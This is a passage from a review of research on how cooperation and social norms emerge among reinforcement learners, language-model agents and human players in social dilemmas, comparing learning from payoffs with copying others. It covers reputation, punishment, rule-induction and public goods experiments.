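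The most important difference is that Vinitsky and colleagues' learners can establish a norm while punishment is still rare, because they respond to who receives the few hits. In the example above, players let 97 out of 100 grey players pass. A conformist would copy this common response and not fire, which would help keep the group without a norm.

The learners' motive is therefore best described as a tendency to join in whatever punishing already happens. It leads them to follow others in choosing whom to punish, but not in deciding whether to punish. Because the designers built this motive in, the learners' success doesn't show that learning from reward alone can create a norm. It does show that learners can come to cooperate without a built-in tendency to copy cooperation, provided they have some built-in tendency to copy punishment. The experiments don't show how weak the inclination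 to punish could be, or whether it would survive if players also lost points each time they hit someone.

### Learning whom to think well of

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed the social bonus and tried to get a norm from the game's own rewards. Their agents play the donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. The agents' only sanction is to refuse help, which again avoids the second-order free-rider problem, but they need some agreement about whom to refuse.

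In the reputation experiments described earlier, the designers usually supplied that agreement as a norm. Here, each of ten agents keeps a rating between −1 and 1 for every other agent, and all ratings start at 0. Nobody tells the agents what earns a high rating or how to treat an agent that has one. Before each game, one part of an agent's neural network revises the agent's ratings using those of its neighbours in a social network. During the game, a second part chooses whether to help. Afterwards, a third part revises the agent's rating of its partner using their last two encounters. All three parts learn from the agent's own payoffs.

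On a network with a few well-connected hubs, the agents cooperated in 72.6 per cent of their choices. Ordinary policy-gradient learners received the same observations but had no special parts for handling ratings. On a fully connected network, they ended up defecting even when helping lowered their payoff by only 0.1.

Song and colleagues' method includes an optional term that pulls an agent's ratings towards the average of its neighbours' ratings, which would be a conformist bias. But they set its weight to zero when all the agents learned together from scratch, so it can't explain the cooperation. They set it to 0.5 only when a single agent joined a population that already followed fixed rules. In one such population, everyone helped only partners whose reputation was above 0.5. The newcomer learned to help often enough to pass that threshold, and when it occupied a hub, the others began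 to help each other too.

The method still builds in a good deal of structure, and changing that structure affects how much agents that learn from scratch cooperate. All the figures below come from networks with hubs.

| Condition | Cooperative choices |
|---|---|
| Ten agents, ratings start at 0, honest gossip | 72.6% |
| Ratings start at −1 | 56% |
| Ratings start at random | 48% |
| Agents can distort the ratings they share | 47% |
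| 30 agents | 39.8% |
| Ratings start at 1 | 38% |
| 60 agents | 33.6% |

The larger groups trained for the same number of steps as the small one, so they might have improved with more training. Cooperation also fell when the researchers removed the part that handles gossip, and it never emerged without the part that learns from encounters.

Song and colleagues consider that a norm has emerged when agents come to rate each other in the same way. This happened on a fully connected network, where the agents developed a strange norm. Helping a partner lowers that partner's rating by about 1, and refusing raises it by about 1. Agents help partners rated above −0.3 and refuse those rated below −0.6. Two agents who start at 0 therefore help each other in one round and refuse in the next, repeatedly. Each earns 0.2 every two rounds, half of what constant cooperation would bring.

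Song and colleagues argue that this pattern is stable. An agent that refuses when it should help receives 0.5, but it then has to help a partner who refuses, which takes away 0.3 and leaves it with the same 0.2. However, this assumes that the agent returns to the rule afterwards. Under the rule as they summarise it, an agent's next move depends on its own last move and not on its partner's, so a player who always refused would receive 0.5 every two rounds without ever helping.

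The trained networks use more information than this summary includes, such as the agent's own reputation, so an agent that always defects might do worse against them than it suggests. But agents on the edges of the hub network usually helped partners who had just refused them. These agents agreed on how to treat each other, and many cooperated, but there is little sign that they cooperated because defectors fared worse.

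Some of the cooperation could come from the training update and not from the rewards. An agent chooses its action using the ratings it has before the game, but the update evaluates that action using ratings revised after the game, which already reflect what both players did. An ordinary policy-gradient update uses only what the learner knew when it chose. The altered update doesn't have to favour whichever action earned more.

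### Assuming that a norm exists

A learner can pick up norms much faster if it takes for granted that there are some. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give their agents a list of 68 possible rules and the assumption that everyone follows the same ones. Each agent then updates its belief in every rule by Bayes' theorem:

P(rule | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | rule) × P(rule)

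Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a rule forbids taking apples from other people's land. It then sees someone walk past an apple there. If people walk past 90 per cent of the time when the rule exists and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't, the agent's estimate rises to 19 per cent. After it sees this three more times, its estimate reaches 96 per cent. The agent learns this without taking an apple itself or seeing anyone punished for taking one.

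In the experiments, a newcomer watched three experienced agents harvest apples and clean a river under five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas Köster and colleagues' berry foragers trained for about a billion. But the newcomer started with a list of possible rules that included the right ones and could plan using a model of its surroundings, while the foragers started with no concept of rules.

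By the end, the newcomer had found 83 per cent of the real rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it believed in were real. For example, agents concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, when in fact the river never got that dirty because others kept cleaning it. The newcomer also remained unsure of a real rule that farmers must pay cleaners in apples, because farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner they owed.

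Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then put three learners together with no experienced agents and no existing norms. Every few steps, each learner picked some rules to follow, favoring those it thought more likely to exist already. When the others saw it obey a rule, they took this as evidence that the rule existed and became more likely to follow it too. The learners came to agree on a set of rules without any punishment.

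Many of these rules were useless. They could spread without benefiting anyone because the learners had a built-in reluctance to break any rule they believed in. The groups that settled on blue berries also arrived at a norm regardless of whether it was useful, but they did so by amplifying an early pattern of punishment, whereas these learners amplified an early belief.

Rules also have to survive when members of a group leave. In another experiment, novices regularly replaced older agents. A ban on overharvesting survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, because a novice could learn it from everyone. Duties attached to one role, such as cleaning, did not reliably survive even with lifetimes of 600 steps, because a novice had only one other agent in its role to learn from.

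| Study | What the agents worked out | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Musolesi | When to punish and cooperate | The definition of just punishment, and a net reward for it |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Which work to do and whom to punish | A public record, visible signs of free-riding, and a bonus for joining in |
| Song and colleagues | How to rate others and how to act on ratings | Honest gossip, one number per agent, and separate parts for handling it |
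| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Which rules to follow | A list of rules, the belief that others share them, and a wish to obey |

### Language models as newcomers

Language models learn the idea of a norm from human text, so a designer doesn't have to supply it. In their NormGym experiments, Li and colleagues tested whether this helps models work out an unfamiliar norm from what happens around them. The 50 hidden norms cover where people may go, how they may move, how they queue, and who gets which seat or door.

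Claude Opus 5 did best of the models, with a success rate of 55.3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol completed its task without breaking the norm in 44.0 per cent of test episodes. When the researchers told it the norm, it succeeded in 90.7 per cent, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. Human participants reached 88 per cent, although this figure counts only the best performance on each norm.

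Li and colleagues also trained deep Q-learners from scratch, with a million steps for each norm. The learners succeeded in 8.0 or 12.7 per cent of episodes, depending on the type of network. The weaker version completed every task when there were no penalties for collisions and violations, but reached only about 11 per cent of its goals when there were, so it had not learned to avoid sanctions while still reaching its goals.

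Li and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was inferring norms or copying the majority. They took eight norms on which the model had a perfect score and gave everyone else in the community an extra habit unrelated to the norm. A model that copied the majority would have picked up the habit. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the rule.

The learners in Vinitsky and colleagues' study had a public record of sanctions, so they could learn from every one. The language models' beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents were forbidden to come within six squares of a member of another group. It saw other agents do this 173 times without penalty, but revised the belief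 only after it received a sanction itself. Most human participants, by contrast, said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

Li and colleagues also used rewards to train a small Qwen model to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke the norm. Its success rate on norms it had not been trained on rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent.

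## What a built-in tendency to copy adds

Most of the learners described so far did not copy others, and some of them still learned to cooperate. To measure what copying adds, researchers need to compare learners with and without a tendency to copy in the same game. Few studies do this, and those that do usually change something else as well.

### Copiers and Q-learners on a grid

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues made one such comparison in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024), which Zheng and colleagues summarised in their 2026 review. They put 10,000 players on a square grid whose edges join up. Each player starts a public goods game with its four nearest neighbours and can contribute 1 unit. Because each game has five players, it is a social dilemma for any multiplier r between 1 and 5.

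In one version, players used the Fermi rule to copy neighbours who earned more. In another, every player was a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and an exploration rate of 0.01. Each learner's input was whether its neighbours included more cooperators, more defectors or equal numbers of both. A third version also let Q-learners stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1.

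| Players | Multiplier at which cooperation appears | Net loss per unit contributed, in a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Copiers | 4.59 | 0.08 |
| Q-learners | 3.29 | 0.34 |
| Q-learners that can stay out | 2.02 | 0.60 |

The Q-learners began to cooperate in a much harsher dilemma than the copiers did. The gap was slightly larger when the copiers all updated at once, as the Q-learners did, because the copiers then needed a multiplier of 4.80. The 2.02 figure isn't a fair comparison with copying because the copiers had no option to stay out.

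Cooperation first survives at these thresholds, but it is not yet common. At a multiplier of 4.60, only about 13 per cent of the copiers cooperated.

### How copying spreads both cooperation and defection

The copiers that cooperated formed clusters, while the cooperating Q-learners were scattered over the grid. The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 helps to explain the difference. Suppose each player on the grid plays it with all four neighbours and treats them alike.

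| Situation | Cooperator next to a defector earns | Defector next to a cooperator earns |
|---|---|---|
| One defector among cooperators | 5 | 12 |
| Straight border between cooperators and defectors | 5 | 3 |
| One cooperator among defectors | −4 | 3 |

A lone defector earns more than its neighbours, so they copy it and defection spreads. At a straight border between cooperators and defectors, each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and each defector has only one, so the cooperators earn more and the same copying rule spreads cooperation.

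A reward learner on that border would behave differently. A cooperator there earns 5 but would earn 9 by defecting, because its neighbours would still help it in that round. A copier doesn't discover this because it only compares its 5 with a defector's 3. In effect, it attributes rewards that came from its neighbours to its own cooperation. Clusters protect cooperation among copiers partly because of this mistake.

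Even on a grid, copying sustains cooperation only if cooperation is productive enough. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* gives the standard condition for large networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours and payoffs only slightly affect whom people copy. Cooperation tends to spread from a single cooperator only if b/c is greater than the number of neighbours, so with four neighbours, b must be more than four times c. If everyone plays everyone, there are no clusters, and *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that copiers all end up defecting.

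The Q-learners cooperated mostly when defectors outnumbered cooperators around them. With a multiplier of 3.3 and one cooperating neighbour, a contributor earns 0.32 and a free-rider earns 0.66. If that neighbour also stops contributing, the free-rider earns nothing. Zheng and colleagues argue that learners that value the future cooperate to avoid this outcome. Consistent with this, cooperation disappeared when the discount factor was low or the learning rate was high. But the action that a typical learner valued more kept changing, and it defected most of the time, so these learners had not settled into a stable habit of cooperating.

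### Another comparison gives a different ranking

In *GRPO-GCC* (2025), by contrast, copiers cooperated more than ordinary reward learners did in a public goods game on a grid. All of them started from the same positions.

| Study | Multiplier | Copiers | Q-learners | Policy-gradient learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 4.0 | No lasting cooperation | Some cooperation | Not tested |
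| *GRPO-GCC* | 4.0 | Just under 60% cooperate | About 41% cooperate | All defect |

*MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also found that policy-gradient learners defect, in a game where each player's total payoff comes from five overlapping groups. The learners defected in all 50 runs at every multiplier below 5 and cooperated in all 50 at every multiplier above 5. At a multiplier of 5, a contributor gets back exactly what it gave, so the learners cooperated only when the game was no longer a dilemma.

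A bonus for having cooperators nearby lowered the learners' threshold to 4.4. Because the bonus also counted the learner's own cooperation, it added 0.75 to the reward for contributing. Contributing to all five groups reduces a player's payoff by 5 − r, so the bonus makes contributing worthwhile when r is above about 4.25. The learners were therefore mostly responding to a direct reward for cooperating.

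The information available to Q-learners also matters. Fan, Song and colleagues (*Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation*) note that in most earlier studies Q-learning failed to produce cooperation when everyone met everyone or had equally many neighbours. Du, Li and colleagues (2026, *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule to improve structured cooperation*) gave Q-learners on a grid only their own last action as information. These learners cooperated little until the researchers added a reward for reputation, which rose whenever a player cooperated. The learners in the 2024 comparison could observe how most of their neighbours had acted, which may explain much of their success.

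The 2024 comparison shows that cooperation on a grid doesn't require copying. It doesn't show that learning from reward generally works better, because its two kinds of players also differed in what they saw, whether they explored and how much they valued future rewards.

According to Zheng and colleagues' review, studies that mix the two kinds of rule in one population often find a proportion at which cooperation is higher than under either rule alone. In *Emergence of cooperation in a population with bimodal response behaviors* (2022), some players on a grid copy others using the Fermi rule, and the rest play tit-for-tat. Contact between copiers lowers cooperation when there are too many of them, and only about half of all actions are cooperative when there are too many tit-for-tat players. A balanced mixture can reach full cooperation, with most of the increase coming from the copiers.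 However, the tit-for-tat players reciprocate by a fixed rule, so the study doesn't test copying mixed with learning from reward.

### Whom to copy makes a large difference

Copying successful groups favours cooperation far more than copying successful individuals does. In the four-player game with a doubled pot, a free-rider grouped with three contributors ends with 50 tokens, while each contributor ends with 30. Someone who copies the richest individual therefore copies the free-rider. But this group averages 35 tokens, compared with 20 in a group where nobody contributes, so someone who copies a random member of the richer group has a three-in-four chance of copying a contributor.

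Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, compared these rules on 12,082 small networks of overlapping groups. Copying successful groups led more than half the players to cooperate in the long run on 99.69 per cent of the networks, even with a multiplier below the average group size. Copying successful individuals did so on only 0.02 per cent. When players could also copy each other's copying rules, cooperators tended to adopt the group-based one.

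Copying people with prestige can also support cooperation, if contributing earns prestige. Battu and Srinivasan (2020), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games*, simulated 100 players who contributed when enough others had done so. Players copied each other's thresholds for contributing, based on both payoff and prestige. Contributions stayed high when prestige mattered more than payoff, and cooperation failed when payoff mattered strongly. But the model's rules favoured copying contributors, because each contribution raised a player's prestige by 1 and each refusal lowered it by 1.

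All these comparisons are between different kinds of copiers. They show that some forms of copying are much better for cooperation than others, but not whether copying is better than learning from one's own rewards.

### Rewarding learners for matching a leader

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, added a social motive to reinforcement learners directly. They trained two kinds of deep actor–critic learners together. "Innovators" were self-interested, while "imitators" received a pseudoreward for being about as helpful as the innovator:

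−(imitator's helpfulness − innovator's helpfulness)²

If the innovator's recent helpfulness is 5 and the imitator's is 2, the penalty is 9 before scaling. If the imitator raises its helpfulness to 3, the penalty falls to 4. The imitator also loses reward if it helps more than the innovator does, so the rule can spread selfishness as well.

In one version, the researchers defined helpfulness themselves, for example as the amount of waste a player had recently cleaned up. In the other, each imitator trained a network to estimate how much an innovator's action changed the imitator's future reward. In the two-player Coin Game, this network learned to score taking a coin of the other player's colour as clearly negative and taking a coin of one's own colour as near zero.

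They tested the learners in the Coin Game and in two five-player games, Cleanup and Harvest, each with one innovator and four imitators. In Cleanup, players have to remove waste from a river before apples can grow. Harvest is like Perolat and colleagues' apple game. Groups with imitators earned more than groups of selfish learners in all three games. In Cleanup, several imitators joined the innovator when it went to clean the river. In Harvest, selfish learners ate most of the apples very early in each episode, whereas groups with imitators eventually learned to make them last.

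The innovator cooperated because the imitators responded to what it did. When Eccles and colleagues let several copies of an innovator trained in Cleanup keep learning together without imitators, the copies soon cleaned much less.

The imitators were also penalised for actions that the innovator would rarely take. This penalty is closer to ordinary copying, and on its own it did no better than selfish learning. It makes an imitator resemble the innovator over many episodes, but the imitator doesn't respond to selfish behaviour within an episode, so the innovator has no reason to change. Without the penalty, matching helpfulness worked in only some runs. The network that estimated helpfulness had trained only on the innovator's actions, so its estimates were poor for actions the innovator rarely took. The penalty made cooperation more reliable by discouraging those actions.

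Eccles and colleagues' result is therefore evidence for a built-in tendency to reciprocate, with copying as a useful addition. Their method also requires the imitator to see the innovator's situation and actions. When the imitator learns what counts as helpful, both players need the same options and payoffs, because a network trained on the innovator also scores the imitator. A group in which one player can only clean and another can only harvest would not meet this condition.

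Later researchers kept reciprocity but did not require players to match a leader. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), a learner receives a pseudoreward for helping agents whose actions raised its own rewards and harming those whose actions lowered them. These learners led ordinary self-interested partners to act in ways that benefited both. Weis and colleagues' learners, described earlier, learned to reciprocate without such a pseudoreward, but they needed varied partners during training.

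### Language models that see how others are doing

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, studied groups of ten agents fishing from a shared lake. Each agent must eat a fixed amount every round and starves if its wealth falls below zero. Agents choose how hard to fish and whether to punish another agent. They can also learn from others' results, and each round they propose and vote on a rule for the group. Nobody tells them exactly how their choices affect the fish stock or their payoffs.

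The researchers removed voting, learning from others, or both, and measured how many rounds passed before the fish ran out or an agent starved. Each run lasted at most 50 rounds.

| What the language models had | Average survival, in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither learning from others nor voting | 16.2 |
| Learning from others only | 17.6 |
| Voting only | 27.1 |

Average survival across all the conditions was 21.0 rounds. Assuming every condition had the same number of runs, groups using the full system with both features survived for about 23 rounds, fewer than groups with voting alone. The disadvantage was clearest in groups that started with selfish instructions, which survived for an average of 38.2 rounds with voting alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents in such groups may imitate whoever is doing well in the short term, which makes overfishing worse.

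This design doesn't isolate the effect of copying. Gupta and colleagues also built simple rule-based agents that copied the strategies of higher earners, but the table covers only language models, which had no copying rule. "Learning from others" meant a model's prompt included information about other agents' fishing and earnings. The model could use this information to copy someone or to work out how the lake was doing, so removing it tests the information's overall value. A test of copying would give all agents the same information and make only some of them adopt the strategies of high earners.

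Information about others can have a much larger effect in other settings. In *NetworkGames* (2025), language models with different personalities played cooperation games on networks. Their cooperation rate fell from about 45 to 25 per cent when they had no information about how their neighbours behaved. This experiment also changed what the models knew, not whether they tended to copy.

### Speed, agreement and newcomers

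Copying could speed up learning, because a copier can adopt a good strategy without first trying the bad ones. Direct comparisons in social dilemmas have had mixed results. The Q-learners in the 2024 grid study took longer to settle than the copiers, whereas the reinforcement learners in *GRPO-GCC* generally settled faster than copiers. Settling quickly isn't always an advantage, since the ordinary policy-gradient learners in that paper settled on defection.

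Learners without a built-in tendency to copy may also learn faster by observing others. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), ordinary policy-gradient learners had difficulty learning from experts in a world with few rewards. When they also had to predict what they would see next, they learned to use the experts' behaviour and outperformed learners that had trained alone. The task was not a social dilemma, however, so following an expert never meant giving up reward for someone else's benefit.

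Conformity could help a group agree on one norm. *Conformity enhances network reciprocity in evolutionary social dilemmas* (2014) supports this for players on a grid who copy one another. When all players copied those who earned more, defectors took over. Replacing some of these players with conformists let cooperation survive, because conformists smoothed the borders between cooperators and defectors. If everyone was a conformist, payoffs no longer affected the outcome. The study doesn't test whether conformity would help reward learners. The language models in the fishing experiment did benefit from a shared rule, but they chose it by voting.

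Copying could also pass a cooperative strategy to newcomers, who would not have to discover it themselves or learn it by being punished. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested a version of this over ten generations of language-model agents. In each round, one agent could give up some of its resources, and its partner received twice that amount. The top-earning half of the agents survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after seeing those of the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably rise with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

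Passing on strategies therefore preserved and improved cooperation only with some models. It isn't clear that copying successful agents caused the increase among Claude agents. New agents might have made any advice they received more generous, whether or not it came from successful agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) notes that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged their design could not rule this out. A control group in which survival did not depend on earnings would have helped test this possibility. Showing what transmission itself added would also require a comparison with new agents that saw no earlier strategies.

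Conformity also helps to preserve defection in groups where most members defect. This matters for Henrich and Boyd's proposal that good norms spread from one group to another. In the PsyPost article *Game theory research finds conformism can have dramatically bad consequences*, one of the researchers who modelled this process explained that cooperators who arrive in a group of defectors earn less than the defectors and are in the minority, so payoff-biased imitation and conformity both lead them to stop cooperating. In these models, conformity tended to hinder the spread of cooperation, even though it can help a group that already cooperates to resist defectors.

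## Whether people learn to cooperate from payoffs or by copying

The copying rules in these simulations are assumptions about how people behave, and experimenters have tested them mostly with repeated public goods games. Players usually begin by contributing around half of what they have and then contribute less and less.

### Two explanations for falling contributions

One explanation is that most people are conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute as long as others do. When some groupmates give less than they hoped, they cut their own contributions, which disappoints others in turn. The rival explanation is that players want to earn more but misunderstand the game at first. They gradually learn that contributing loses them money, much as a reinforcement learner would.

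Ordinary experiments can't easily show whether people learn from payoffs or copy others, because players see both their groupmates' contributions and their own earnings after every round. A player who gives less after a bad round may be retaliating or trying something that pays better.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, gave players these two kinds of information separately. At a Swiss university, 616 participants played nine rounds in 154 groups of four. Each player received 20 units per round, and every unit contributed returned 0.4 to each member of the group. Contributing everything therefore left a player with 12 units less than contributing nothing, whatever the others did. The groups differed only in what players saw after each round.

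| What players saw | Groups | Change in contributions per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about −1.0 |
| Groupmates' contributions | 53 | −1.9 |
| Their own earnings | 40 | −3.6 |
| Both | 40 | about −3.4 |

Players who saw only their earnings cut their contributions from 49 to 18 per cent of their units over the nine rounds. Those who saw only their groupmates' contributions cut theirs from 47 to 29 per cent.

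Showing players earnings as well as information about their groupmates made contributions fall 1.5 points per round faster (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.5). Players could already work out the earnings from the contributions. For example, a player who gave 10 units and saw that the others gave 30 in total could calculate that they earned 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26. A conditional cooperator who understood the game would therefore have no reason to react to seeing that number.

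Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing groupmates' contributions small or negligible. Contributions fell 0.9 points per round faster when people saw them than when they saw nothing, but the confidence interval runs from about 2.2 points faster to about half a point slower. With only 21 groups that saw nothing, the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as that of earnings. It provides better evidence that people learn from payoffs than that they ignore each other.

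Before and after the main game, the participants made the same decision with three computer players that chose at random. No other person could benefit, yet 82 per cent contributed something the first time, and the average contribution was 41 per cent. The second time, the average was between 27 and 35 per cent, depending on the feedback they got in the main game, and it fell most among people who had seen their earnings. Only a quarter knew that the contribution that would earn them the most in a single round doesn't depend on what others give. When asked about their motives, 54 per cent said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, and 28 per cent to avoid unequal outcomes.

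### Playing without knowing it

*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) describes a way to remove social motives. Players decide how many virtual coins to put into a box that gives uncertain returns. They don't know they are playing a public goods game with other people, so they can't be trying to be fair or to encourage others to contribute.

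In the original experiments, players who did not know they were in a group first put in 40 to 50 per cent of their coins, and about 15 per cent by the sixteenth and last round. Contributions followed nearly the same path when players knew they were in a group. A high starting contribution is therefore weak evidence of generosity, because people who know nothing about the game also start near the middle.

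The matching averages show that self-interested learning would be enough to produce the decline, but, as Burton-Chellew and West acknowledge, they don't prove that people in the open game were learning from payoffs. Players in the open game responded somewhat to their groupmates' contributions, but only when they couldn't see what the groupmates earned.

Hidden players also affect each other's learning, so in 2022 Burton-Chellew and West replaced them with computer players that put in a random number of coins from 0 to 20. People learned at about the same rate as before. How much they learned depended on how clearly their earnings reflected their own choices. The table gives the variation caused by others as a standard deviation, calculated from the computer players' random choices.

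| Setting | Gain from keeping all 20 coins | Variation caused by others | Coins put in, round 16 | Coins put in, round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 players, 0.4 back per coin | 12 | 3.4 | 4.7 | Not tested |
| 12 players, 0.4 back per coin | 12 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 players, 0.8 back per coin | 4 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 6.2 |

In the first setting, players can easily see the benefit of keeping the coins. In the other two, random changes in what others contribute hide much of that benefit, and people needed 40 rounds to make real progress. The same pattern appears in ordinary experiments. Burton-Chellew and West's *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* compared 237 published public goods games and found that contributions fell more slowly in large groups and where each token returned more to its giver. Generous players might also keep giving for longer when giving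 does more good, but that can't explain why people were slow to learn in the black box.

Some experimenters have reversed the incentive, so that players earn more by contributing a token than by keeping it. Both selfish and generous players should then contribute everything. Many people still hold back at first and give somewhat more as the game goes on. Disappointment with other players can't explain why they start too low.

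### Is it really confusion?

Defenders of conditional cooperation point to experiments in which people say in advance how much they would give for each possible contribution by the others. Many would give more if the others did. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) used a version of this method and identified about a quarter of participants as a distinct group of "strong" conditional cooperators. Burton-Chellew and Guérin reply that people also appear to cooperate conditionally with computers. In their experiment, 53 per cent of participants wrongly believed that the most profitable contribution depends on what others give, which is close to the share experimenters usually classify as conditional cooperators.

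In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) let participants play only after they had correctly answered ten questions about the incentives. By their measure, no more than 4 per cent then misunderstood the game. Participants contributed more when playing with people than with computers, which confusion alone doesn't explain. They still contributed a substantial amount when playing with computers, and Wang and colleagues suggest this was mainly because participants were following social norms.

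Critics doubted that the ten questions had removed the confusion. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that in one of the two experiments 74 per cent of participants still answered wrongly when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. Wang and colleagues had instead asked how much to give if the others have given 30 units. Someone could correctly answer "nothing" and still believe that their own contribution influences the others in the same round. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with fewer questions, so they can't tell what effect the questions had. In their *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues maintain that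 experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

If people contribute mainly by mistake, correcting their mistakes should lower contributions. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told some participants which choices would maximise their own income and the group's. This had no significant effect on how much they gave. That is a serious problem for the confusion account, although the 74 per cent failure rate on a question after ten lessons suggests that people don't always understand explanations. In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) compared an ordinary game with one in which players had little information, and concluded that simple learning could not produce the whole pattern of contributions.

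Payoff learning probably explains much of the decline, while the extra giving to human partners probably reflects some concern for others or for norms. But neither side's evidence supports an imitation bias. Conditional cooperators give out of reciprocity, because others have given, and may have no wish to act like the majority in anything else.

### Copying neighbours who earn more

Burton-Chellew and Guérin never showed players what their groupmates earned, so nobody could copy the most successful. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, varied whether players had this information. They divided 144 people, mostly students, into groups of 16 and placed each group on a four-by-four grid whose edges joined up. Everyone played a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours for 50 rounds and had to make the same choice with all four. All players saw what their neighbours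 had done, but only 80 also saw what their neighbours had earned.

The game was a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, plus 1 for each player. Since b/c was greater than the number of neighbours, simulations of copying predict that cooperation will do well, and the researchers expected 45 to 60 per cent cooperation. Instead, in both versions, cooperation began at 50 per cent and fell to about 30 per cent within ten rounds. Defectors earned more than cooperators throughout.

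The versions differed in when individuals switched between cooperating and defecting. In Grujić and Lenaerts's statistical model, a 10-point increase in the payoff gap raised the odds of switching by about 30 per cent when players couldn't see their neighbours' earnings, and by about 90 per cent when they could. Payoff-biased imitation would produce this pattern. But the analysis treats each decision as independent, when players in the same group influenced each other and there were only nine groups, so the difference is less certain than it appears.

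Grujić and Lenaerts also accept that players may have reacted emotionally to earning less, without intending to copy anyone. Players may also have used their neighbours' earnings as evidence about which action pays, which a self-interested learner that observes others could do without any built-in tendency to imitate. Whatever the reason, responding to neighbours' earnings didn't help cooperation, because the neighbours who earned more were usually defectors.

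### Moody conditional cooperation

In several experiments on networks, people who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. People who had just defected mostly ignored what their neighbours had done and were likely to defect again. Researchers call this moody conditional cooperation.

Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, asked what kind of learning could sustain this behaviour. Each of their 1,000 simulated players followed the moody rule with its own values of q, r and p. A player cooperated with probability q after defecting and with probability r + px after cooperating, where x was the share of its neighbours who had cooperated. The players then adjusted these values by copying neighbours in one of several ways, by calculating the best response, or by reinforcement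 learning. Only reinforcement learning matched the experiments, with stable values and about 30 per cent cooperation regardless of the type of network.

Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, object that these players could hardly have behaved otherwise, because the moody rule was built into them. The learners in their own model have no information about their neighbours' actions. Each has a single probability of cooperating and an aspiration level, which is the payoff that counts as good enough. A learner becomes more likely to repeat its last action if its average payoff is above that level, and less likely if it is below.

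In their game, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, a lone cooperator gets 0 and a lone defector gets 5. If a learner has an aspiration level of 0.5 and currently cooperates half the time, one of the learning speeds Ezaki and colleagues used changes its intended probability of cooperating as follows.

| Its last action | No neighbour cooperated | All four cooperated |
|---|---|---|
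| Cooperated | Falls to 40% | Rises to 88% |
| Defected | Falls to 40% | Falls to 3% |

This learner reacts only to its own payoff, though to an observer it seems to reward its neighbours' cooperation. Defecting always gives a payoff of at least 1, which is above the learner's aspiration, so it is satisfied with defection whatever its neighbours do. In the simulations, players who had just defected showed little response to their neighbours or a slightly negative one, as in the human experiments.

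Ezaki and colleagues' model produces the pattern only if the aspiration level lies between the payoffs for lone cooperation and mutual defection. The pattern disappears at an aspiration level of 2. Cimini and Sánchez got their best match with aspiration levels between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, where that model fails.

Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, fitted reward-learning models to 4,000 decisions by people in groups of four. Reward learning described the decisions about as well as moody conditional cooperation did, and better than plain conditional cooperation. When the groups changed every round, reward learning did best. But unlike people in earlier experiments, those in stable groups cooperated more when others had, even if they had just defected themselves. The fitted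 aspiration level was below the lowest possible payoff, so the model treated every payoff as satisfactory, though to different degrees.

Reward learning thus succeeds partly because its aspiration level can be changed to fit different patterns. Horita and colleagues also didn't test a model that copies high earners. Cimini and Sánchez did, but they judged it by overall patterns, and Grujić and Lenaerts found that their two versions looked much the same until they examined individual switches.

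### Disapproval with and without consequences

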